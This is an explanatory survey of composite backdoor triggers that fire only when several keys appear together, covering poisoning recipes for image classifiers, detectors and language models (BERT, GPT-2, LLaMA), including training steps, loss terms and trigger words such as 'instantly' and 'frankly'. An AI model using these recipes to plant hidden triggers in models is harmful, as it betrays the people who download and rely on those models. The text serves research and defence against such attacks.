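# Backdoors that need several features at once: how neural networks learn an AND-like trigger, and why such triggers are hard to find

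## What is a backdoor that needs several features at once?

A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone plants in a neural network during training. The network behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the network gives a target output that the attacker chose. In most of the backdoors that researchers have studied, the trigger is a single thing, such as a sticker, a rare word or a fixed phrase. A composite trigger has two or more parts, called keys, and the backdoor should stay inactive unless all of them are present. The keys might be two particular people in one photograph, or one word in the instruction to a language model and another in the text it has to process. An input with only some of the keys is a partial trigger, and most of the difficulty comes from these inputs.

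*You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that respond to who is speaking, traces the general idea to 2013, when Geigel embedded a malicious payload, triggered by a specific input sequence, in a network's weights. It also notes that a trigger can now be a set of smaller strings scattered over a conversation instead of a single string.

### The ordinary, one-part backdoor

The usual method is data poisoning. The attacker adds doctored examples to the training set, each containing the trigger and carrying the wrong label, and lets training do the rest. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, did this to a detector for American traffic signs. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto training pictures of stop signs and relabelled those pictures as speed-limit signs. The finished detector read 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs.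 Its average accuracy on clean pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained detector. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the detector labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

The text version works the same way, with a rare word such as "cf" in place of the sticker.

### Features, activations, logits and softmax

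A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer below, multiplies them by learned weights, adds a learned constant and passes the result through a non-linear function:

aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

The numbers aᵢ are the layer's activations. A feature is any property of the input that some of these activations track: an edge, a patch of yellow, a face, the word "cinema". The last layer produces one raw score for each possible label, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

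pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a picture shows a dog and a bicycle, and the logits are 4 for "dog", 3.5 for "bicycle" and 0 for "tree". Softmax gives about 62%, 37% and 1%. The classifier reports "dog", but the evidence for the bicycle is still there in the second logit. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, built their attack on this observation: when objects from several labels appear together, all of those labels get large logits, even though only one wins. So an image classifier already holds the raw material for a rule about two things at once, before anyone poisons it. (A language model ends in the same step, with pieces of words in place of labels.)

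A one-part backdoor needs little more than a detector that raises the target label's logit when the trigger is present. Gu and colleagues found something close to this in their traffic-sign networks, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the backdoor pattern was in the picture. A composite trigger needs more, because detecting either key alone must not be enough to activate the backdoor.

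### The truth table, and what each metric measures

With two keys there are four cases.

| First key | Second key | Output the attacker wants | Metric that covers this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | correct output | clean accuracy |
| present | absent | correct output | false trigger rate |
| absent | present | correct output | false trigger rate |
| present | present | target output | attack success rate |

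Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs with no key. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the full trigger that get the target output. False trigger rate is the share of inputs with a partial trigger that wrongly get that output. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) proposed the false trigger rate in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* because researchers then mostly reported the other two, which don't cover inputs with a partial trigger.

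The number of partial triggers, which contain some but not all of the keys, grows quickly as keys are added. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) points out that n keys give 2ⁿ − 2 partial triggers, which is two for two keys, six for three and thirty for five. An average over them can hide large differences. In one lightly poisoned LLaMA-30B model from the same study, one key alone produced the target output 39.4% of the time and the other key alone 0.55%.

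These rates are also above zero for models without a backdoor. On emotion classification, an unpoisoned LLaMA-7B model had an "attack success rate" of 16.5%, presumably because the count includes messages whose correct label was already the target label. Huang and colleagues exclude such messages from the false trigger rate, which was between 2% and 3% for the unpoisoned model. A false trigger rate of 2% in a backdoored model may therefore be ordinary error.

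### Four kinds of rule that look alike

People use "multiple triggers" loosely, and at least four different rules go by names of that sort.

| Rule | Part of the trigger alone | All parts, wrong arrangement | All parts, intended arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All keys required (AND) | inactive | active | active |
| Any one trigger enough (OR) | active | active | active |
| One long phrase | training does not settle it | training does not settle it | active |
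| Keys in a set order or relation | inactive | inactive | active |

*LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026), a paper on detecting and rejecting individual prompts that carry a trigger for a backdoored language-model add-on, distinguishes between OR and AND triggers. A "multi-trigger" attack (OR) plants several triggers in one model, each of which works independently, while a "composite" attack (AND) needs all of its keys. The names are easy to confuse, and a defence's success against a multi-trigger attack does not show that it works against a composite one.

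A long trigger phrase is easily mistaken for a composite because it contains several words. But if those words always occur together in the poisoned examples, training gives the model no evidence that each one is necessary. *LLM Forensics* (2026), for example, studies fixed trigger sequences that make language models of one and eight billion parameters continue English prompts in French or German. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a large research programme on backdoors, describes triggers made of single words or short phrases, some meaningless and some borrowed from common idioms.

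A trigger can also require its parts to appear in a particular order or relation, which is a separate condition on top of AND. The composite attack in the benchmark that Obidov and Guo used requires its parts to appear in a specified order. For images, Lin and colleagues give the example of an object detector that detects a traffic light wherever a person holds an umbrella overhead, so the person and umbrella must also be in the right pose. A model does not learn the required arrangement automatically. Huang and colleagues trained models with one key in the instruction and the other in the input text, along with examples teaching them to ignore either key alone. The backdoor still fired when both keys were in the same part of the prompt, which had never occurred in training. The researchers had to add more examples to teach the model that placement mattered.

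### Why a high attack success rate does not show an AND

Suppose an attacker trains a network only on clean examples and examples with both keys. The data then fix the top and bottom rows of the truth table (neither key and both keys) but leave the middle two (one key) open. Four rules fit the data equally well: fire on the first key, on the second, on either, or only on both. With three keys, six rows are open and 2⁶ = 64 rules fit, one of which is the AND. All of these rules would have the same clean accuracy and attack success rate.

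Evidence from text models suggests that training tends not to produce the AND. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, tried this simple recipe with pairs of words and found that sentences with only one of the two words set off the backdoor "with high probability".

Yang and colleagues found that part of a long trigger phrase can activate a backdoor almost as often as the whole phrase. They backdoored BERT, an older language model, on film reviews, with the trigger "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". The full sentence produced the target label 95.97% of the time. "I have watched this movie with my friends" produced it 94.41% of the time, and the version ending in "last weekend" 92.65%. The version ending in "at a nearby cinema" produced it only 39.59% of the time, so some parts of the sentence mattered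 more than others. An unpoisoned model gave the target label to 5% to 7% of the same inputs. Many ordinary reviewers write that they watched a film with their friends, and they could trigger the backdoor by accident.

They then trained a second model with three words from that sentence ("friends", "cinema" and "weekend") as keys, and added negative samples, meaning training examples that contain a partial trigger and keep their correct label. The two models make a very clean comparison:

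| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Average false trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence as trigger | 93.41% | 95.97% | 63.85% |
| Three keys with negative samples | 93.49% | 95.66% | 8.35% |

These models are indistinguishable on the first two metrics but differ by a factor of more than seven on the third. The 8.35% figure is not far above the error rate of an unpoisoned model.

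The learned condition can also miss the keys altogether. When Lin and colleagues made poisoned pictures by joining two images without further precautions, the attack succeeded, but often because the network had learned to respond to the visible seam between them. The problem also occurs in newer models and without composites. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in backdoored large language models, words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses, and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. The planted trigger is therefore a poor guide to the rule the model learned, although the researchers chose the alternative words themselves, so the result does not show how far the condition spreads.

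### Familiar things against inserted marks

The parts of a composite trigger can be either features the model already recognises or marks the attacker inserts. Lin and colleagues use features the model already recognises. Their text classifier, for instance, labels a passage "business" when it moves from sports to world news, and no particular word triggers this. Huang and colleagues insert the words "instantly" and "exactly" in two parts of a prompt, or put a red patch in the middle of an image and the word "perhaps" in the question.

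This difference affects how the model learns the middle rows of the truth table, where only one feature is present. An inserted mark has no bearing on the right answer, so the model must learn to ignore a mark that appears alone, and someone has to supply the examples that teach this. When the features are two familiar people, the ordinary training set already contains many pictures of one or the other, labeled with that person's name. These pictures act as negative samples, so the attacker doesn't have to supply them.

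Familiar things also vary in appearance. Any photograph of the two people works, from any angle, whereas a patch is the same small pattern every time. Lin and colleagues argue that a fixed patch becomes an exceptionally strong feature of the target label, which is what scanners look for, and that their own attack adds no such feature. The two kinds of trigger overlap, though, since "Instantly" is an inserted word that every language model has already learned.

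### Who could plant one, and why they would bother

An attacker needs some control over how the victim's model is made. Gu and colleagues described two routes: a user hires a dishonest contractor to train the model, or downloads a ready-made model from an online repository and adapts it. The user can check the model's accuracy on held-out data before accepting it, but this tests only the top row of the truth table. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who publishes a poisoned language model for others to build on, and who needs only about 2.5% of the data from the victim's task. *LoRAScan* describes the most current version, in which the base model comes from a trusted organisation and the backdoor sits in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises the model. The user downloads the adapter from a third party on a site such as Hugging Face.

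In all of these settings, the attacker runs the training. Huang and colleagues assume this too, but their method requires only extra examples and a standard training objective, so an attacker who could only add training data might also be able to carry it out.

Attackers use triggers with several features mainly because a one-word trigger goes off by accident. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) planted backdoors in agents that call software tools and counted accidental activations on 5,000 general-purpose queries. For the Qwen-7B model, the rate was 1.2% with a one-word trigger, 0.3% with two words and 0.2% with three, while attack success stayed above 94% in every configuration. These were ordinary queries rather than deliberate partial triggers, so this rate is not the false trigger rate in the truth table. If the words appeared independently and each alone caused accidental activation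 on 1.2% of queries, a perfect two-word AND would activate by accident on about 0.014% of queries (1.2% of 1.2%), well below the measured 0.3%. The chosen words may tend to occur together, or the models may respond to less than the full combination, and the published rates are consistent with either explanation.

Each key can also be an ordinary word. An attacker with a one-word trigger has to choose a rare word, because a common one would set off the backdoor constantly, and rare words stand out. Yang and colleagues tested a simple filter that deletes each word in turn and flags those whose removal makes the text more predictable. On film reviews, it caught the rare-word trigger 99.96% of the time, but caught the three everyday keys, placed in a natural sentence, only 1% of the time. The long sentence also got past the filter, but honest reviewers would keep setting off that trigger by accident.

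A backdoor that needs several features at once requires more training examples, since every kind of partial trigger may need its own negative samples, and it is sometimes less durable. When Yang and colleagues planted their three-key backdoor using Yelp reviews and then fine-tuned the model on clean film reviews, as a victim might, attack success fell to 40.21%. The whole-sentence backdoor kept 96.01% after the same fine-tuning. In the other two transfers they tried, the three-key backdoor survived, with success rates of 94.23% and 99.94%.

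## How is an image classifier taught to react only to two familiar objects together?

The standard method for images is the composite attack, which Lin and colleagues published in 2020. Their simplest experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes. They wanted a classifier that labelled airplanes and automobiles correctly when either appeared alone, but labelled a picture "bird" when it contained both.

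The attacker needs the original training pictures. The researchers tested a weaker attacker, who has only a finished network and must use it to generate artificial pictures of airplanes and automobiles. The generated pictures were too alike, and the resulting network did badly on composites and even lost accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Three kinds of training picture

Call the two trigger classes A and B and the target class C. The training set then contains three kinds of picture.

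| Kind | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | an unaltered picture of any class | its own class |
| Poisoned | a picture of A joined to a picture of B | C |
| Mixed | two pictures of the same class joined together | that class |

The poisoned pictures teach the classifier the backdoor, while the normal pictures keep it accurate. Because A and B are ordinary classes, the normal pictures include thousands of correctly labeled airplanes and automobiles that appear alone.

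The training set includes mixed pictures because joining two photographs leaves a visible seam. If only the poisoned pictures had seams, the rule "a seam means bird" would fit the training data perfectly, and the network could learn that rule instead of detecting the objects. Mixed pictures put the same seam into every class, so a seam no longer predicts the label. Two joined airplanes labelled "airplane" also work as a negative sample, because they contain a seam but only one key.

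For CIFAR-10, the training set had 25,000 normal, 25,000 mixed and 5,000 poisoned pictures. Lin and colleagues used a smaller share of poisoned examples when there were more classes. The training set for a face recogniser covering 1,283 people had 467 poisoned pictures among roughly 600,000 (0.08%), while the set for a news classifier with four topics had 12,000 poisoned articles among 132,000 (9%).

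### The mixers

A mixer is a program that joins two examples, and its design depends on the data. CIFAR-10 objects fill almost the whole frame, so the mixer cuts two pictures in half and joins half of one to half of the other. It chooses the halves at random so that any important part of an object appears in some of the composites. Face photographs are larger and have spare background, so the mixer cuts out one face and pastes it beside the other, with random flips and a limit on how far the two may overlap. The text mixer cuts at punctuation marks and, in the main experiment, replaces the second half of one article with the second half of another.

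The program makes new composites in every epoch (one pass through the training data), so the network has little chance to memorise particular pairs.

An attacker needs the mixer only for training. To check this, the researchers combined faces by hand in Photoshop, and the backdoor worked on 8 of 9 pictures that showed just the two trigger people. In a test on 1,000 pictures, the size and position of the pasted face made little difference. For the news classifier, they wrote passages that moved from one topic to the other with phrases like "by the way", and these also set off the backdoor.

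### The loss

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Here it has two parts:

loss = CL + α · SIM

CL is the ordinary classification loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the label in the training set. For a poisoned picture that label is C. SIM is a contrastive loss, which applies only to pictures labelled A, B or C, and α sets its weight. A contrastive loss works on embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents its inputs. In its standard form, two pictures whose embeddings lie a distance d apart contribute

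- d² if they have the same label,
- max(0, m − d)² if they have different labels, where m is a chosen margin.

Pictures with the same label therefore move together, and pictures with different labels move apart until the margin separates them. Since a poisoned picture carries label C, this term pulls the airplane-automobile composites towards real birds and away from lone airplanes and automobiles, which is the separation an AND needs. Lin and colleagues say they added the term to make training more stable. Their ablation on CIFAR-10, a set of runs that each leave out or change one ingredient, varied the data and the trained layers but not this term, so how much the term contributes is unclear.

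### The seam and the 98.4% success rate

| CIFAR-10 network | Normal / mixed / poisoned pictures | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 50,000 / 0 / 0 | 82.7% | – |
| All three kinds | 25,000 / 25,000 / 5,000 | 82.4% | 80.8% |
| No mixed pictures | 50,000 / 0 / 5,000 | 81.2% | 98.4% |
| No normal pictures | 0 / 50,000 / 5,000 | 78.7% | 79.9% |
| Last layer retrained | 25,000 / 25,000 / 5,000 | 80.9% | 22.5% |
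| Last three layers retrained | 25,000 / 25,000 / 5,000 | 82.7% | 62.8% |
| Last five layers retrained | 25,000 / 25,000 / 5,000 | 82.3% | 77.0% |

The attack in the third row failed, despite having the highest success rate in the table, because the network learned to detect the seam between the two halves of the picture and hardly used the airplanes and automobiles. The researchers examined the network with ABS, a scanner that looks for suspicious neurons and reconstructs a trigger from them. The reconstructed trigger was a straight line matching the cut between the halves, and adding this line to ordinary pictures produced the target label every time.

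The success rate didn't reveal this because the same mixer made the test composites, so they all had seams too. The 98.4% measures how well the network detects a seam. The 80.8% in the row above measures something harder and closer to what the attacker wanted, and the network in that row also escaped the scanner. Joining two frogs and counting how often the network classifies the result as "bird" would test directly whether it reacts to the seam, but the paper reports no such count, so the evidence comes from the reconstructed line.

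Leaving out the normal pictures weakened the backdoor less but hurt the classifier more, lowering its accuracy by four points. In the researchers' plots, the mixed pictures clustered tightly while the normal ones had many outliers, so mixed pictures alone give the network too narrow a sample of each class. ABS flagged this network too, this time through an image filter that made it output the target label. The researchers again attribute this to the cropping boundary, which is a little puzzling, since every class in this training set had boundaries.

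In the last three rows, the attacker starts from a trained clean network and retrains only its upper layers. Retraining just the last of the seven trainable layers can only reweight features that the clean network already computes, and it gave a success rate of 22.5%. Retraining the last five recovered most of the backdoor's effect.

How many layers an attacker must retrain seems to depend on the task. Retraining only the face recogniser's three fully connected layers, which sit on top of thirteen convolutional ones, gave 86.3%. Retraining the fully connected layers of the CIFAR-10 network, also its last three, gave 62.8%. The two experiments differ in image size, mixer and network, so they don't isolate a cause. One plausible reason is that two whole faces side by side give the upper layers more information than two half-objects in a 32-pixel frame.

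### Seven tasks, and two ways of testing

Lin and colleagues planted composite backdoors in four classifiers and three object detectors. An object detector draws a box around each object in a scene and names it.

| Task | Clean network | Backdoored network | Success, trigger only | Success, trigger plus other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition (CIFAR-10) | 82.7% | 82.4% | 80.8% | – |
| Traffic signs | 94.5% | 94.0% | 85.6% | – |
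| Face recognition | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| News topics | 89.7% | 88.5% | 89.2% | 84.1% |
| Object detection (COCO) | 0.568 | 0.567 | 0.721 | – |
| Object detection (VOC) | 0.737 | 0.734 | 0.678 | – |
| Object detection (ILSVRC) | 0.646 | 0.632 | 0.536 | – |

In a trigger-only test, the input contains A and B and nothing else of interest. In a trigger-plus-other test, the researchers add A and B to a picture of a third person, and the attack succeeds if the network classifies the picture as C instead of that person. Ordinary backdoors work like the second test, because a sticker has to override whatever it is stuck on. The success rate was about five points lower in the second test, presumably because the third person's features interfere with the combination of A and B. The result is still strong, since no poisoned training picture contained a third person.

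The images in the two low-resolution tasks have no room for a third object. The detectors classify each object separately, so adding A and B to a scene would not change the labels of the other objects.

The detector scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones. The paper's headline figure of 76.5% average success is the mean of all seven trigger-only entries, so it mixes mean average precision with percentages of pictures. The four classifiers alone average about 85%.

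More keys cost little. With three trigger people the face recogniser's success rate was 85.0%, and with four it was 83.6%.

### When the objects must also be in the right position

Scenes in detection datasets already contain several objects, so an attacker can look for natural photographs of the chosen combination and doesn't need a mixer. For their umbrella trigger, which makes the detector report a traffic light, Lin and colleagues turned "holding overhead" into four conditions on the boxes around the two objects:

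- the centre of the umbrella is above the top of the person's box;
- the person's centre lies between the left and right edges of the umbrella;
- the boxes overlap, with an intersection (the area they share) of more than 7% of their union (the area they cover together);
- the person's box has between 0.6 and 2.4 times the area of the umbrella's, so that both are about equally far from the camera.

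This backdoor scored 0.769 when trained on natural photographs and 0.727 when trained with a mixer. It also worked on a few photographs the researchers took themselves. Other combinations in the paper include a person walking a dog, reported as a stop sign (0.75), and a keyboard next to a mouse, reported as a toaster (0.521).

The spatial condition probably adds very little work for the attacker. The COCO training set has over 115,000 pictures, and many of them must show people without umbrellas, or umbrellas that are folded, leaning or standing on a beach. These pictures keep their correct annotations, so they already serve as negative samples for both the objects and their position, whereas Huang and colleagues had to write their own negative samples.

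*Clean-image Backdoor* extends the same idea to an attack that changes only the labels. The target is a multi-label classifier, which lists everything in a photograph, and the trigger can be a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light together in one unaltered scene. The attacker can make the classifier miss an object that is there, report one that isn't, or misname one. Because the attacker doesn't edit the pictures, the classifier can't learn to react to seams left by editing.

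### Faces outside the training set

Face verification is more general than face recognition that chooses from a fixed list of people. A network turns each photograph into an embedding, and two photographs count as the same person if their embeddings are close enough. Training usually uses triplets: an anchor picture a, a positive p that should be close to it, and a negative n that should be far away. The standard loss is max(0, d(a,p) − d(a,n) + m), where d is the distance between embeddings and m is again a margin.

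To plant the backdoor, Lin and colleagues used four kinds of triplet.

| Anchor | Should be near | Should be far from |
|---|---|---|
| A or B alone | the same person | C |
| A or B alone | the same person | A and B together |
| C | A and B together | A or B alone |
| A and B together | C | A or B alone |

Every row in this training set separates a lone trigger person from either the target or the composite, which directly addresses partial triggers. The network was trained on one face collection and tested on another with different people. It was right on 88.6% of clean comparisons, and the attack succeeded 80.1% of the time. No accuracy is reported for a clean verification network, so the backdoor's effect on accuracy is unknown.

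They then measured the distances between the embeddings and found that those of the two trigger people, A and B, had moved far apart, to a distance of more than 12. This is possibly because a picture of both people would naturally land between them, in a region that now has to belong to C. If A and B were close together, there would be little room for that region. But without the same distance in a clean network, it is hard to tell how much of the gap the backdoor caused.

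### Which partial triggers did anyone count?

The paper has no table of false trigger rates, but some can be estimated from its clean accuracy, because the ordinary test set contains the keys when they are familiar objects. Airplanes and automobiles make up a fifth of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, and the backdoored network lost 0.3 points of accuracy. If that whole loss came from lone airplanes and automobiles being misclassified as birds, it would be an extra 1.5% of them. The same calculation gives 2.4% for the news classifier, where the trigger topics cover half the articles. So a single key rarely activated the backdoor on these two tasks.

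The sum is less informative for faces. Two people are only about 0.16% of the 1,283 on the list, so the network could misname them constantly with hardly any change in its overall accuracy. Lin and colleagues report that it correctly identified people shown alone 99.7% of the time, but this figure equals the overall accuracy and seems to be an average over everybody.

A more serious gap concerns pictures that pair one key with something else, such as an airplane next to a ship, or one of the trigger people beside a stranger. The training sets contained no such pictures, so the classifiers weren't taught how to label them. The closest evidence in the paper is a chart made for a proposed defence, for which the researchers joined CIFAR-10 pictures from random pairs of classes. Composites containing an airplane were usually labelled "airplane", and the next most common label was "bird". But some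 of these composites also contained an automobile, and the chart doesn't separate them from the rest. For triggers made of three or four people, the researchers didn't report what happens when only two or three of them appear together. For the umbrella trigger, the paper shows an example picture in which the umbrella isn't overhead and the backdoor stays inactive, but it doesn't report how often this happens.

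Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023) got a less favourable result when they repeated the attack in *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits to read a joined 0 and 1 as a 2. The attack succeeded 95.4% of the time, but clean accuracy was only 86.1%, compared with 99.1% for their unmodified network. Zeros and ones are about a fifth of all the digits, so misreading many single zeros and ones as 2s could account for the thirteen-point loss. General damage to the classifier could also explain it, and the published figures don't show which happened. The result also comes from a rival group, which ran the attack for comparison with its own.

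Their own attack is more useful here, because they measured both kinds of partial trigger. It combines an inserted mark with a natural feature that has no bearing on the label: a white square plus rain on a traffic sign, for example, or a white square plus glasses on a face. Half of the poisoned pictures have both and carry the target label. The other half, which they call cover samples, have the square without the feature and keep their correct label. Pictures with the feature and no square are already in the training set. With poisoned data alone and no other control over training, they got these rates:

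| Natural feature | Both present | Feature without square | Square without feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black paper (digits) | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Rain (traffic signs) | 98.9% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Glasses (faces) | 98.4% | 7.5% | 5.6% |

The highest false trigger rate in any task was 9.6%, in one of the face experiments. When the attacker also controlled the loss and could give the cover samples extra weight, no false trigger rate exceeded 3%. On traffic signs with 1% of the data poisoned, the full trigger worked 72.4% of the time and the square alone worked 21.5% of the time. With 4% poisoned, the full trigger worked about 92% of the time and both false trigger rates were below 5%. More poisoning here makes the full trigger work more often and also strengthens the AND requirement, because half of the added pictures are negative samples.

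### N-to-One: several inserted marks and no negative samples

The N-to-One attack inserts several marks into a picture, and only the full set should activate the backdoor. Xue and colleagues introduced it in 2020 with visible marks. Xue, Ni and colleagues (2022) then made the marks invisible in *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*. They hid two bytes of data in each of a colour picture's red, green and blue channels by slightly changing the wave patterns that make up small blocks of the picture.

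Xue and colleagues train the network in nearly the opposite way to Lin's group. They make three copies of each picture they poison, put a mark in a different channel of each copy, and mislabel all three as the target class. The full trigger never appears in training. The method relies on poisoning few pictures, so that each mark alone is only weak evidence for the target class but all three together are enough.

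| Marks present | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Red only | 25.04% | 24.24% |
| Green only | 24.23% | 22.78% |
| Blue only | 25.33% | 23.93% |
| All three | 90.22% | 89.53% |

*M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022) describes N-to-One as a backdoor that fires when all of its separate triggers are present. In the paper's results, a single trigger produced the target label about a quarter of the time, which contradicts Xue and colleagues' conclusion that one trigger cannot activate the backdoor. That rate is about three times the average false trigger rate of Yang and colleagues' three-key text backdoor.

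Judging by these rates, the network seems to add up evidence from the marks. Independent pieces of evidence add on the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)). On that scale, one mark at 25% is −1.1 and three marks at 90% is +2.2, so each extra mark adds about 1.65. Two marks should then come to about 0.55, or a success rate of roughly 63%. This estimate is crude because the published rates are averages over many pictures and the researchers did not report results for pairs of marks in the three-mark network. But if it is roughly right, two of the three marks activate the backdoor more often than not.

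The attacker cannot fix this by poisoning more data, because that also makes a single mark more likely to trigger the backdoor. As the poisoned share rose from 1% to 5%, the attack's success rate rose from 22.78% to 98.22% with all three marks and from 12.78% to 70.56% with one. A version with two marks came closest to an AND, succeeding 86.65% of the time with both marks and around 14% with either one alone.

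*A4O* (2025) also inserts several kinds of trigger into the same picture, and calls this an extended form of single-trigger attack. A high success rate for such a combination doesn't show that every trigger in it is necessary, just as a high success rate for a long trigger phrase doesn't show that every word is necessary.

### Composite triggers in traffic

The features that form a trigger can also be a car's position and behavior. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on a model that self-driving cars use to predict where nearby vehicles will go. The attacker drives a car near the victim, and that car's behavior is the trigger. In the composite version, the attacker's car must be in a particular place relative to another vehicle and also brake. The model then predicts that the other vehicle will brake, or turn right,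 when it will do neither.

The measure of success was the average distance in metres between the predicted path and the false path the attacker wanted, so lower is better for the attacker. A clean model's ordinary prediction error was 3.5 metres. Position alone was a poor trigger: with 10% of the data poisoned, the error on the false path was 5.6 metres for a car in front and 5.9 for a car behind. Braking alone, at random positions, was worse, at over 6.4 metres. The composite trigger needed only 5% poisoned data to reduce the error on the false path to about the model's ordinary error, and predictions in normal traffic got worse by less than a metre.

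The combination was easier to learn than either part, probably because it contradicts less of the training data. Many ordinary cars are 25 metres ahead of another vehicle, so a backdoor triggered by position alone conflicts with many clean examples. Few cars are in that position and also braking in the required way. The same clean examples should also teach the model to ignore position by itself, much as lone airplanes do in CIFAR-10. Messaoud and colleagues didn't test this directly. They trained the position and braking triggers as separate backdoors, and never tested the composite model on a car in the right place that kept its speed, or one that braked somewhere else.

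## How is a language model taught to ignore part of the trigger?

An attacker who inserts words into text usually has to write the negative samples, unlike an image attacker whose keys are familiar objects. For instance, few messages in a training set contain the word "frankly", so the attacker needs examples that contain it without the other key and are still paired with the correct answer.

### Pairs of words

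In 2020, Zhang and colleagues taught language models to ignore partial triggers using "logical triggers", which join words with "and", "or" or "xor" (exactly one of the two). Suppose the trigger is "Alice and Bob". Their program generates a sentence containing both names, inserts it into a training text and attaches the target output. It also generates one sentence with only "Alice" and one with only "Bob", and inserts each into a text that keeps its correct output. Each poisoned text therefore has two of these negative samples.

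The sentences have to look natural, so the researchers adapted GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to write a sentence that includes given words and fits the surrounding text. After a line about a popular Netflix series, it wrote "Alice's boyfriend Bob is a great fit for this series."

They trained models with and without the one-word sentences and tested them on inputs containing only one of the two words. BERT and XLNet, a model of the same generation, were used to detect toxic comments. GPT-2 was used to continue a text, and the backdoor was meant to make the continuation abusive.

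| Model | Measure, on inputs with one key | Without negative samples | With negative samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | correct labels (higher is better) | 57% | 94% |
| XLNet | correct labels (higher is better) | 20% | 98% |
| GPT-2 | toxic replies (lower is better) | 55.2% | 8.9% |

Without negative samples, XLNet misclassified four out of five comments that contained only one of the two trigger words. It had learned something close to "either word is enough". BERT, trained with the same recipe, made this mistake only about half as often. GPT-2 gave toxic replies to 8.9% of prompts with one trigger word, which is far below the 94.9% with both words but about twice the 4.2% with neither.

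In these tests the victim trained only a small classifier on top of the language model or, for GPT-2, left most of the backdoored model unchanged. When the victim fine-tuned all of GPT-2 on clean text, the rate for a single key fell to 21.5% without negative samples and 1.2% with them.

Requiring both words did not consistently lower the attack's success rate. BERT labelled 99.3% of harmless comments toxic when the trigger was one noun, and 94.8% when it was a noun and a verb. In question answering, where the attack succeeds if the model picks its answer from the inserted sentence, the pair did better than the single noun, succeeding 92.5% of the time against 83.0% for BERT and 97.1% against 78.8% for XLNet.

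### Three words, and only their embeddings

Yang and colleagues extended the idea to any number of words. Their three-key backdoor for film reviews ("friends", "cinema" and "weekend") takes four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on clean reviews.
2. Take 10% of the reviews that don't have the target label, insert all the keys at random positions, and give these reviews the target label.
3. For every choice of all but one of the keys, insert those keys into 10% of the reviews of each class, and leave the labels as they are.
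4. Train on these two sets, but change only the embeddings of the trigger words.

The negative samples have to come from every class. Suppose the target label is "positive", so the poisoned reviews start out as negative ones. If the attacker also took all the negative samples from negative reviews, every training review with just "friends" and "cinema" would be labeled "negative". The model could then learn that this pair indicates a bad review, which would be an accidental second backdoor.

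Step 3 also skips most of the partial triggers. With three keys, it covers the three pairs but none of the single words. This is reasonable if each added key can only push the model closer to the target label, because a model that doesn't predict that label with two keys then won't predict it with one. But the training doesn't enforce that condition.

The results on film reviews held on four other datasets. The three-key version's average false trigger rate was 4.11% on Amazon reviews, 5.50% on Yelp reviews, 8.89% on tweets and 10.27% on Jigsaw online comments, and its attack success stayed above 97%. Backdoors that used a whole sentence as the trigger had average false trigger rates between 55% and 99% on the same datasets. Each average covers only five fragments of the trigger sentence, so it could mask a combination with a high rate.

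The researchers also checked that the film-review model had learned the trigger words rather than the sentence around them. Four differently worded sentences containing "friends", "cinema" and a mention of the weekend all activated the backdoor, with success rates between 95.66% and 95.80%.

### One key in the instruction, one in the input

Prompts to a language model often have an instruction, such as "Detect the sentiment of the sentence", followed by an input, such as the sentence itself. Huang and colleagues, whose Composite Backdoor Attack appeared in 2023 and in its published form in 2024, put one key in each. They used five open models of six to seven billion parameters (and two larger ones for comparison) and three text datasets:

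| Dataset | Key in the instruction | Key in the input | Target output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (short messages, six labels) | "instantly" | "frankly" | "joy" |
| Twitter (hate speech) | "instantly" | "exactly" | "Normal" |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | "consider" | "done" | a malicious link at the end of the reply |

The same study has experiments with an image and a text key, which involve further complications.

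Training minimises the sum of three average losses:

E[L(M(p), s)] + E[L(M(p₊), s₊)] + E[L(M(p₋), s)]

Here M(p) is the model's output for prompt p, and L measures how far that output is from the one in the training set. In the first term, p is a clean prompt and s is its correct output. In the second, p₊ contains both keys and s₊ is the target output. In the third, p₋ contains only some of the keys, and the correct output is still s. Since p₊ and p₋ may differ by a single word, the model can make both losses small only if its output depends on the combination of keys.

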